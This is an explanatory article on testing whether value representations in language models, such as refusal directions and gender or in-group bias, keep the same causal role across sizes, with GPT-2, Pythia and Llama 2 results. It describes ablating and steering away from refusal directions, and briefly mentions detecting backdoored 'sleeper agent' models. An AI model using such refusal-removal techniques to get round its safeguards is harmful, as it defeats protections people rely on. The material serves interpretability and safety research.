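# Measuring whether a value representation keeps the same causal role as language models grow

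## What it means for a value representation to keep its causal role

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. A value representation is a pattern in those numbers that tracks a value-laden disposition of the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have found patterns that track whether the model is about to refuse a request, whether it approves of a statement about how people ought to live, and whether it will drop a correct answer because the user objects.

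Researchers do much of this work on small models, which take less compute to inspect and modify. The models people rely on are often many times larger. If a value representation plays the same causal role at both sizes, a safety team can develop a monitor or a correction on the small model and have some reason to expect it to work on the large one. If the role changes with size, a finding such as "refusal depends on this one pattern" may be true of the small model but not the large one. Testing this requires a definition of "the same causal role" that an experiment can check.

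### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token's position in the text, a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write a layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, they are:

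m = h + attention(h)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

Here h is the vector as the layer receives it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the information at a single position. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Experimenters can learn from altering the vector at layer 15, for example, because every later layer then works from the altered version.

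The number of entries in the activation vector h is the model's width. The 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has a width of 4,096, so h is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a unit vector r (a vector of length 1) in that space, and the dot product h·r gives the position of h along r.

Researchers look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction r, so that h·r measures how strongly the concept is present and adding more of r changes behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that works in some settings. It fits many concepts, but others seem to lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. Even where a direction controls refusal, other structures in the same model may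 control it too.

A popular way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, for example requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. Run all of them, record the residual stream at one chosen layer and position, average within each set, and subtract:

v = mean(h for refused requests) − mean(h for answered requests)

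Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector r. In a toy model of width 2, suppose the refused requests average (3, 1) and the answered ones average (0, −3). Then v = (3, 1) − (0, −3) = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r = (0.6, 0.8).

The recipe leaves open which token position, layer and prompts to use. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, and picked a layer near the middle of each network by looking at the results. A badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of prompting for the same behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. "The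 refusal direction" of a model therefore depends partly on the prompts used to find it, and a comparison between two sizes should at least use the same prompts and the same rule for choosing a layer.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. One might train a logistic regression to take h and predict whether the request was harmful. If it succeeds on new requests, the information is there. (It helps to train a second probe on random labels, since a flexible enough classifier can learn almost anything, and to count only the first probe's advantage over the second.)

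A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two experiments that test this. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues used probes to find properties such as parts of speech, then deleted what the probes had found. High probe accuracy did not guarantee that the deletion would make the model much worse at predicting words. Models therefore use some of the information a probe can read, but may leave some of it unused.

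If a direction is used only for monitoring, it may not matter whether it drives behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger switches on. Its direction came from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. But a direction can be excellent for detection in two models and drive behaviour in only one of them, so a probe that works at both sizes does not show that the direction has the same causal role in both.

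### What stands in for values

The experiments that bear on model size use several kinds of value representation. Some researchers look for a direction that separates value statements a model endorses from ones it rejects. Others look for a direction for each of the ten basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as self-direction and security. Refusal of harmful requests is a popular choice because it is easy to score. Other experiments study giving in to pressure, where a model abandons an answer because the user pushes back, and gender bias, as when a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about a doctor with "he".

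Each of these is a proxy, made up of a tendency in a model's outputs under test conditions and an internal pattern that accompanies it. A model might refuse to explain a poison because something in it works to avoid harm, or because training tied certain words to a stock apology, and a refusal rate doesn't distinguish these causes.

There is also direct evidence that different measures of a model's "values" agree poorly, some of it collected in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cultural values. Shen and colleagues compared the value weights they had probed from a model with its ratings of the matching actions and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, several of them not significant or even negative. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values a model expressed and its behaviour in a donation task. A third study found a median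 rank correlation of about 0.04, effectively zero, between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for a model's internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Interventions test the last two. But Yetman takes no position on whether such states amount to thoughts or beliefs, and the account covers only states that track how things are, not desire-like states that would push the world towards how it ought to be. A value in the ordinary sense is surely at least partly desire-like, so even if a direction passed every test below at every model size,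 that would not show that the model values anything.

### Three interventions

The tests check whether a representation is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient, and neither property implies the other. A representation is necessary if the behaviour weakens or disappears without it, and sufficient if putting it in place is enough to produce the behaviour.

Ablation removes something and asks about necessity. To ablate a direction, the experimenter takes the dot product of the activation with r, which says how much of r is present, and subtracts exactly that much:

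h′ = h − (h·r)r

In the toy model, take an activation h = (5, 5). Its dot product with r is 7, so the subtraction removes 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. If refusals drop, the model needed that component to refuse at its usual rate. (Later layers can write the direction back, so some experimenters repeat the subtraction at every layer.)

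Zero sounds like a neutral setting, and Marshall and colleagues point out that it often isn't. In the toy numbers, refused requests average 2.6 along r and answered requests average −2.4. Ablation moves every activation to 0, roughly halfway between, where neither kind of request normally sits. Their correction subtracts the component along r and then adds back the component that answered requests typically have:

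h′ = h − (h·r)r + (h₀·r)r

where h₀ is the average activation for answered requests. This is more than tidiness. Plain ablation of the refusal direction had worked on Llama 2. On a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, it was far too strong and the output collapsed into strings of digits and fragments, while the corrected version gave coherent text. The same formula can be a clean cut in one model and a blow to the head in another, and anyone comparing two sizes has to check which they are looking at.

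Ablation can also understate how much a representation matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss backup components, parts of a model that are normally idle and take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study they cite, the backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, so a part that contributed ten units would appear to contribute three. A weak ablation effect can therefore mean either that the representation matters little or that backup components compensated for its loss.

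Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with a real activation from another, so researchers don't have to define what "absent" means. The two runs use prompts that differ in one respect. To study giving in to pressure, both prompts could contain the same factual question, followed in one by a neutral remark and in the other by the user insisting on the wrong answer.

1. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save its activations.
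2. Run it on the second prompt, the destination, and at a chosen layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from the destination's normal answer towards the source's.

Overwriting the whole vector means setting h′ = h_source. To test a single direction, the experimenter swaps only the part that lies along it:

h′ = h_dest + ((h_source − h_dest)·r)r

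Researchers usually summarize a patch's effect as the fraction of the gap it closes, which is the patched score minus the destination's score, divided by the source's score minus the destination's. Suppose the score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and it is 4 in the calm run (the source) and −2 in the run with pressure (the destination). If the patch raises the score in the run with pressure to 1, it closes 3 of the 6 units, or half the gap. This fraction is easier to compare between models than raw logits, but Barez and colleagues warn that it becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ, because the denominator approaches zero, and that it can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

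Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on the direction of copying. Call the run that shows the behaviour clean and the other corrupted. Copying from corrupted to clean ("noising") tests whether a signal is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from clean to corrupted ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logic puzzle that the two tests can disagree completely. Suppose a refusal requires signals A and B together. Corrupting A alone stops the refusal, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, restoring A brings the refusal back, but corrupting A changes nothing, because B still produces the refusal. If a small model needs both signals and a large model needs only one, noising alone would make A look essential in the small model and irrelevant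 in the large one, and denoising alone would give the reverse.

The need for matched pairs limits patching, since many value questions have no obvious "same prompt without the value in it". Where researchers have preference data, they can use each pair of preferred and rejected answers for the two runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching the models that score such answers, takes this approach. Patching finds only what differs between the two members of a pair.

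Steering is the simplest of the three. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether adding more of a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. The number α sets how much is added, and making these amounts comparable between models of different sizes is a separate problem. When Marshall and colleagues added the refusal vector to Llama 3 8B Instruct with α = 1, the model declined to list things to keep in mind when changing careers, saying it could not give guidance on illegal or harmful activities. Unlike ablation, a negative α subtracts a fixed amount of the direction regardless of how much was there to begin with.

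Steering results are easy to over-interpret for two reasons. Braun notes that, for many behaviours, the vector works on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs. Strong steering may also change the output through pathways that the model never uses without intervention, which is why Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an account of the mechanism. If a vector induces refusal at both model sizes, ablation and noising are still needed to test whether refusal normally depends on that direction in either model.

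### Causal role as a profile

Since each test can succeed where another fails, no single number will serve as "the causal role". It is better to define the role as a profile with five entries, each measured in the same way in every model:

- what sets the representation, meaning which inputs move activations along the direction and how far;
- the effect of removing it;
- the effect of adding it;
- specificity, or how much of the effect depends on this direction and would not follow from any disturbance of equal size;
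- reach, or which other behaviours change along with the one of interest.

Barez and colleagues measure the effect of removal with a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of the behaviour after ablation to the behaviour before. They also recommend matched random controls, which supply the fourth entry. The score they call specificity is closer to reach. It divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours, so a value near 1 means the intervention had little effect on the controls.

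An invented example shows how some entries can change while others stay the same. A small and a large model from the same family each have a refusal direction, and the experimenter measures the following.

| Entry | Measurement | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it | Gap along r between harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Removing it | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after | 90% → 50% | 90% → 78% |
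| Adding it | Refusal of harmless requests, before and after | 2% → 62% | 2% → 60% |
| Specificity | Drop in refusal from a random disturbance of equal size | 1 point | 1 point |
| Reach | Refusal's share of all measured changes after removal | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The last row is calculated from three behaviours. In the small model, removal lowers refusal by 40 points, changes the rate of giving in to pressure by 6 and changes arithmetic accuracy by 4, so refusal's share of the total change is 40 out of 50. In the large model, the changes are 12, 7 and 5, so refusal's share is 12 out of 24.

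The necessity score in the second row falls from 0.44 to 0.13, so the large model can mostly refuse without this direction, perhaps because it has a second route to refusal or a backup that takes over. The direction is also less specific to refusal, since removing it now disturbs other things about as much. A probing study, which would measure only the first row, or a steering study, which would measure only the third, would miss these changes and report that the representation survives scaling.

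### "Significant in both" and "the same in both"

Suppose each model in the example received its own random sample of 400 harmful requests. Removing the direction turned 160 refusals into compliance in the small model and 48 in the large one, and no request changed from compliance to refusal. Both drops are many standard errors from zero, so a paper could truthfully report that ablation significantly reduced refusal at both sizes. A hurried reader would conclude that the direction does the same thing in both models, even though the effect is more than three times as large in the small one.

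Each significance test compares one model's effect with zero, and neither compares the two models with each other. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out that two significant results can differ radically in size. It also describes the opposite mistake, inferring a difference because one result is significant and the other is not, in a well-known experiment on the hormone oxytocin. The hormone had a significant effect in a game involving trust (p = 0.04) but not in a control game (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust, but they never tested whether the two effects differed. It is easy to make the same mistake when steering has a significant effect in a small model but not in a large one.

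The quantity to estimate is therefore the difference between the effects. Here it is 40 − 12 = 28 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about 23 to 33, so the role has changed.

Showing that a causal role has stayed the same takes more than failing to find a significant difference, because a small or noisy experiment can miss differences that exist. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, describes the standard remedy. Before looking at the data, the researcher sets a margin around zero, bounded by the smallest difference that would matter in each direction. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference above the upper bound and a difference below the lower one. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

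If the margin is 10 points either way and removal had lowered the large model's refusal rate by 36 points instead of 12, the difference between the models would be 4 points. With 400 requests per model, the interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6, just inside the margin, so the researcher can say that this entry of the profile is the same for practical purposes. With 100 requests per model, the same estimates would give an interval from −7.3 to 15.3. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also extends past the margin, so the experiment is too small to settle whether the entry is the same. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the habit of reporting such an outcome as "no difference" as long criticised but still common.

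The margin is a judgement, and it has to be set before the results are known, because afterwards one can always find a margin wide enough to fit them. Ten points might be enough for a general claim about mechanism but far too loose for a safeguard that has to hold nearly every time, so each entry of the profile needs its own margin. The interval covers only uncertainty about requests. Because the example has only two models, adding prompts cannot show whether another pair, or the same pair retrained from a different random start, would have the same gap. It also cannot show whether the gap is due to size or to some difference in training data.

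### Models of different width

If two models have different widths, it is meaningless to ask whether their directions are the same vector. If the small model's residual stream has 2,048 entries and the large model's has 4,096, the dot product of their directions is undefined. Researchers also cannot patch activations directly from one model into the other, or steer one with the other's raw vector.

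Comparing the coordinates of directions from two independently trained models would not show whether they have the same causal role, even if the models had equal width. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same computation and different coordinates. Entry 7 in one model therefore has no particular relation to entry 7 in the other, and two directions could have the same causal role with a cosine similarity (the dot product of two unit vectors) near zero.

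Some tools learn a translation between models' activations. A crosscoder, for instance, uses a separate encoder for each model to map activations of different widths into a shared space. The learned translation introduces errors of its own. For example, crosscoders have made features appear exclusive to one model when the other had them too.

The simpler option is to compare things that don't depend on a model's width, such as effects and patterns of similarity. A drop in refusal of 40 percentage points means the same in a model of any size, which is why the profile consists of behavioural changes, fractions and standardised gaps. To compare patterns of similarity, a researcher with a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values can compute the cosine similarity of every pair of directions within each model. This gives 45 numbers per model, which the researcher can use to check whether values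 that are close together in the small model are also close together in the large one.

These two comparisons test different claims. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where models converge on the same internal representations, from weak universality, where they converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently. They find the weak version better supported, partly because the measures of representational similarity behind the strong version have proved fragile. There is little evidence about values in particular. Researchers have probed and steered cultural value directions inside individual models, but Didenko and colleagues note that this work does not establish that different models use the same direction. A matching pattern of similarities would show that two models arrange their values alike, but measuring the effect of removing one of those directions requires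 an intervention inside each model.

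## Activation patching across sizes: gender bias in GPT-2 and circuits in Pythia

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of a value-laden disposition across model sizes. The researchers measured gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's family of language models, at five sizes from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They then traced which parts of each model contributed to the bias.

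### Gender bias as a mediated effect

Causal mediation analysis comes from the study of treatments and outcomes. It measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug may give patients headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which also affects their health. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig and colleagues treat a neuron (one entry in the model's activations) or an attention head as the mediator. An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer, each of which draws on earlier words in its own pattern.

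One set of prompts combines 17 templates with 169 professions to give unfinished sentences such as "The nurse said that". The score is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. The intervention replaces the profession with a word that settles the gender the other way, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". In their worked example:

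1. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The score is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14.
2. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the score is about 13.1.
3. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The other two effects come from activation patching between these two runs:

indirect effect = (score with "nurse" in the text and the mediator at its "man" value) / 0.14 − 1

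direct effect = (score with "man" in the text and the mediator at its "nurse" value) / 0.14 − 1

Suppose, in a made-up example, that giving a group of neurons their "man" values raises the score on the nurse sentence from 0.14 to 0.70, so the indirect effect is 4. If holding the same neurons at their "nurse" values lowers the score on the man sentence from 13.1 to 12.54, the direct effect is 88.6, and the two effects sum to the total effect. The direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total in a nonlinear network, but Vig and colleagues found that they nearly do for GPT-2's attention heads.

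A second set of prompts, from the Winobias dataset, depends on working out whom a pronoun refers to. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the model can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he", and the score compares the two continuations.

### What changed with size

The table gives the total effects Vig and colleagues found. The third column shows the Winobias measurement repeated with total variation distance, which uses absolute changes in probability instead of ratios.

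| GPT-2 version | Parameters | Winobias, distance | Winobias, ratio | Professions, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82M | 0.358 | 0.118 | 131 |
| Small | 117M | 0.405 | 0.249 | 112 |
| Medium | 345M | 0.438 | 0.774 | 116 |
| Large | 774M | 0.425 | 0.751 | 97 |
| XL | 1,558M | 0.456 | 1.049 | 225 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, probably because they reproduce their training text more accurately, biases included. On Winobias, the ratio score supports this, rising ninefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the distance score rises by only about a quarter. On the professions, the effect shows no trend across the four smaller models, then jumps in the largest. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older model families that fill in missing words, the effect on professions is smaller in the large version than in the base version (1.8 against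 3.7 for BERT, and 1.8 against 29.6 for RoBERTa).

It is also unclear how much of the rise is bias. On the full Winobias set, the smallest GPT-2 scores only 0.012, against 0.660 for XL. Its higher score of 0.118 comes after Vig and colleagues dropped, separately for each model, the sentences with negative or very small effects. A model can show this bias only if it links the pronoun to one of the two people, so part of the rise may come from better reading. On the profession prompts, the measure mixes bias with ordinary pronoun agreement, and the mixture could shift with size. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a score of 1 on the nurse sentence, but if its response to "man" were unchanged, its total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, well above zero.

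The location of the effect varies less with size. On Winobias, the attention heads with the largest indirect effects are in the middle layers at every size. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matches the effect of patching all of them, and the first six that the search picked are in layers 4 and 5. The share of heads needed hardly changes with size. It is 6%, 7%, 8% and 6% in the four versions up to large, or about 4 heads in the smallest model and 43 in the large one. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) cites later studies that also found biased attention in the middle-to-late layers, with only a few heads showing pronounced stereotyping.

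The effects of neurons are distributed differently from those of heads. On the profession prompts, they are strongest in the word embeddings (each word's starting vector) and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle of the network. This is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the patch changes the profession word itself, and replacing enough of a word's embedding amounts to replacing the word.

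Two of the results look like real changes in causal role. First, most of the Winobias effect bypasses the attention heads in the smallest model but runs through them in the other four. Second, neurons have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and this gap is wider in XL than in the smallest model. The sum of the effects from patching each neuron separately falls from 6.8 in the smallest model to 2.9 in XL, while patching all the neurons at once gives the total effect, which rises from 131 to 225. Whether neurons appear to matter more or less in the larger model therefore depends on whether a researcher patches them jointly or one at a time.

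### Circuits in Pythia

Vig and colleagues ranked parts by how much of the effect they carry, without working out how the parts combine. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked about the combination. They looked for circuits, where a circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task when the experimenter corrupts everything else. Their models were from Pythia, an open family whose sizes share one architecture and training setup, with 154 saved snapshots of each model from the course of its training. They used four tasks:

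- indirect object identification, where "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary";
- gendered pronouns, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he";
- greater-than, where a war that began in 1732 should end in a later year;
- subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are".

Patching every connection separately would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate how much performance would change if a given connection carried its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance. They did this in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at snapshots spanning 300 billion tokens of training.

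Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text, and the types of attention head that support the tasks also appeared at similar points. For the task with the two names, Tigges and colleagues also worked out the algorithm. One group of heads detects which name has occurred twice. A second group passes this information on, which directs later heads away from the repeated name. A third copies the remaining name to the output, helped by heads that lower the repeated name's score. To check each step, they disabled the heads responsible and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disabling everything that could feed that step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, at every size from 160 million parameters up and at every snapshot they checked after the circuit had formed. One small difference was that the 160-million-parameter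 model did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repetition.

The heads kept changing function during training, though performance stayed level throughout. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head raised the probability of the next item in a sequence (Friday after Thursday) until near the end of training, when a head six layers later took over that function.

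Tigges and colleagues also report that circuits grow with model size. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for two other tasks and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Each correlation is based on at most six models, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the greater-than correlation exceeds that threshold. The growth is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak for gendered pronouns, the task closest to a social bias.

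### Same role, different parts

After head 6 of layer 4 drops out, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model is no longer the same by its list of parts, but it is the same by the job that each group of heads does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) lists several ways to match components between models, including what they do, where they sit, which other components they interact with and how they develop in training. It treats a match in function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

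Heads in models of different sizes mostly have to be matched by function or relative depth, since head 6 of layer 4 in a 12-layer model has no direct counterpart in a 36-layer one. For example, on one WinoBias sentence, a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small attends to the person who fits the stereotype, and a head in layer 4 attends to the other person. In the distilled model, the heads that do this are in layers 3 and 2.

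Models of the same size can also differ in this way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in random seed. In each model, it tests all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on the two-names task, and it finds different circuits in models with the same accuracy. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares families of models with about a billion parameters and concludes that no single circuit underlies a capability across them. So if a small and a large model use different heads for refusal, that alone is weak evidence of an effect of scale, because two small models might differ as much.

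Matching parts can also mislead in the other direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which a name-copying head performed the same function across prompt templates while the signals inside it changed entirely.

### When different circuits are interchangeable

Makou and colleagues tested how much can be inferred from a difference between circuits. They gave five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a pure copying task in which the model is given a sequence of words followed by a repeat of its beginning and must predict the next word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in all.

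In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for different frequency bands had an overlap of only 0.37 (shared connections divided by all distinct connections in either circuit), but the connections unique to one band were nearly as useful for the others. When Makou and colleagues added one band's unique connections to the core that all conditions shared, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, 81% to 97% of the benefit carried over to other bands. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the copying intact in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task to begin with.

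Much of the apparent specialisation was noise in the search. When Makou and colleagues extracted circuits three times from the same band, using fresh words each time, only 21% to 27% of connections in the 1.4-billion-parameter model appeared in all three, though the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. If a network has redundant routes, the search can choose among many that are nearly equivalent, and small differences in the input can change which ones it selects. The choice of search method matters at least as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one of those methods' circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

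Makou and colleagues ran a control to check that their test would not classify everything as interchangeable. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used separate components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

"One mechanism" here means one mechanism within each model. Makou and colleagues did not move circuits between sizes, which nobody could do directly. Their result points to a measurement problem in comparing sizes, because a single circuit from a small model and a single circuit from a large one will differ for reasons unrelated to what either does.

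Makou and colleagues' second warning is that correlations pooled across models can mislead. Across all five models, the share of the network that a circuit occupies correlated at 0.96 with the share of its connections common to all conditions, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01. Small models have circuits that fill much of the network and overlap heavily, while large models have circuits that fill less of it and overlap less, so pooling the models creates a trend that exists within none of them. Pooling can also reverse the sign of a correlation. The proportion of heads taking part in a circuit correlated with the layer where a probe worked best at −0.94 across the pooled models, but at +0.18 within them. This is Simpson's paradox, and by their count it affects 47 of the 80 pairings they checked between a circuit's structure and its performance.

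They name Tigges and colleagues among the studies at risk. The charge doesn't quite fit the headline correlation between model size and circuit size, because a single model has only one size and there is no within-model trend to reverse. The choice of how to measure circuit size can still mislead. In the copying task, circuits averaged about 915 connections in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 3,580 in the 410-million-parameter model, because the larger model has fewer layers and heads. As a share of all connections, circuits shrank from 31% in the smallest model to 3% in the largest. Whether circuits "grow" therefore depends on whether one measures the number of connections or their share of the total, and on the network's shape as much as its parameter count.

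The paradox is a more direct threat to studies of value representations. Suppose someone pools refusal directions from five model sizes and finds that ablating the direction removes more refusals in models where the gap between harmful and harmless requests along it is wider. The two quantities might be correlated only because both vary with model size. To show that the gap predicts the effect of ablation, they would need to find the same relation within individual models, for instance across layers or training snapshots.

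### From checkable answers to values

The Pythia result is encouraging for learning about large models from small ones, but the tasks made it more likely. Each task has a right answer, training text rewards every model for finding it, and all but the weakest Pythia model ended up about equally good, so it isn't surprising that they settled on similar algorithms. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching an answer, may behave differently. Value-laden choices are probably among them, since a model can arrive at the same refusal in more than one way. The gendered-pronoun task doesn't supply the missing evidence about values, because it tests whether a model matches "he" to "Paul", which is agreement rather than stereotype. Tigges and colleagues also did not work out the algorithm models use for this task or test whether it stayed stable across sizes.

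*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying a value-laden disposition. It examines the tendency of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". The sentiment gap in generated text was nearly identical in three of the models (0.057 to 0.059) and about twice as large in Llama-2. Internally, the models were less alike. The connections most important for positivity about "us" and those most important for negativity about "them" overlapped by 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3.

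Prama and colleagues suggest that larger models keep the two tendencies more separate, but they warn that the four models differ in too many ways to support a scaling law. Their comparison also calls for caution because it used the top 300 connections in every model, which is 0.9% of the candidates in GPT-2 Small but 0.06% in the Llama models. Given the copying experiments, low overlap by itself is weak evidence of separate roles. It would help to know whether patching the "us" connections leaves negativity about "them" unchanged.

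To test for specificity, the patching experiments also corrupted an equal number of random connections. Corrupting the top 1% of connections lowered the bias score by 3.2% in GPT-2 Small and 35.6% in Llama-3, while corrupting random ones lowered it by 1.6% and 9.9%. The larger model is more sensitive to both, so comparing 3.2% with 35.6% overstates the difference. The patches also badly damaged the models' general command of language, so some of the drop in bias may be a side effect of that damage.

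The models picked up all these biases from text, whereas developers deliberately train models to refuse, usually after the models have learned to predict text. That later training can change which connections matter most, apparently more in some models than in others. When Prama and colleagues trained their models further on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top connections for positivity about "us" and Llama-2 kept 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of them and Llama-3 kept none. These overlaps don't show whether the connections' roles changed too, but two chat models could differ in how they refuse even if their base models worked alike.

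## Steering strength and reliability: refusal in Llama 2 and tests in other families

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and released them with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This allows a fairly direct test, across model sizes, of one entry in the causal profile, the effect of adding a refusal direction. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* and found a weaker effect in the larger models. Experiments on other families and behaviours don't show the same decline. Some also measure reliability, meaning how consistently a vector has the intended effect across individual inputs, which an average can hide.

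### Refusal at 7B, 13B and 70B

Ali and colleagues used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a version of the difference-in-means method that uses matched pairs. They took the following steps at each model size.

1. They took harmful requests with two lettered answers. In one example the user asks for help with stealing money, answer (A) declines and answer (B) starts to give tips.
2. They ran the model on each request with the refusing answer and again with the complying one, and recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer.
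3. For each layer they averaged the differences (refusing minus complying) and rescaled the result to the differences' average length.
4. On a separate set of requests they added the vector at one layer, or subtracted it, and recorded how far the probability of the refusing answer changed. They repeated this for every layer.

The steering effect peaked at about 0.4 of the network's depth, which is near layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, layer 16 of 40 in the 13B model and layer 32 of 80 in the 70B model. At every size, steering the model away from refusal had a clearly larger effect than steering it towards refusal. The best layers for the two directions were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and identical in the 70B model. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models may allow more precise steering, but these small differences are weak evidence for that.

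They summarised the decline in strength with an exponential curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

At 7B the exponential term is 2.4 × 0.053, or 0.127, so y is about 0.21. At 13B the term is 0.010 and y is about 0.09. At 70B the term is effectively zero and y is about 0.08. If y is read as a change in probability, these values are 21, 9 and 8 percentage points.

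About 92% of the decline occurs between the 7B and 13B models. The 70B model responds to steering almost as much as the 13B model, although it is more than five times as large. Steering may weaken with size, or the 7B model may be unusually easy to steer. One model at each size is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

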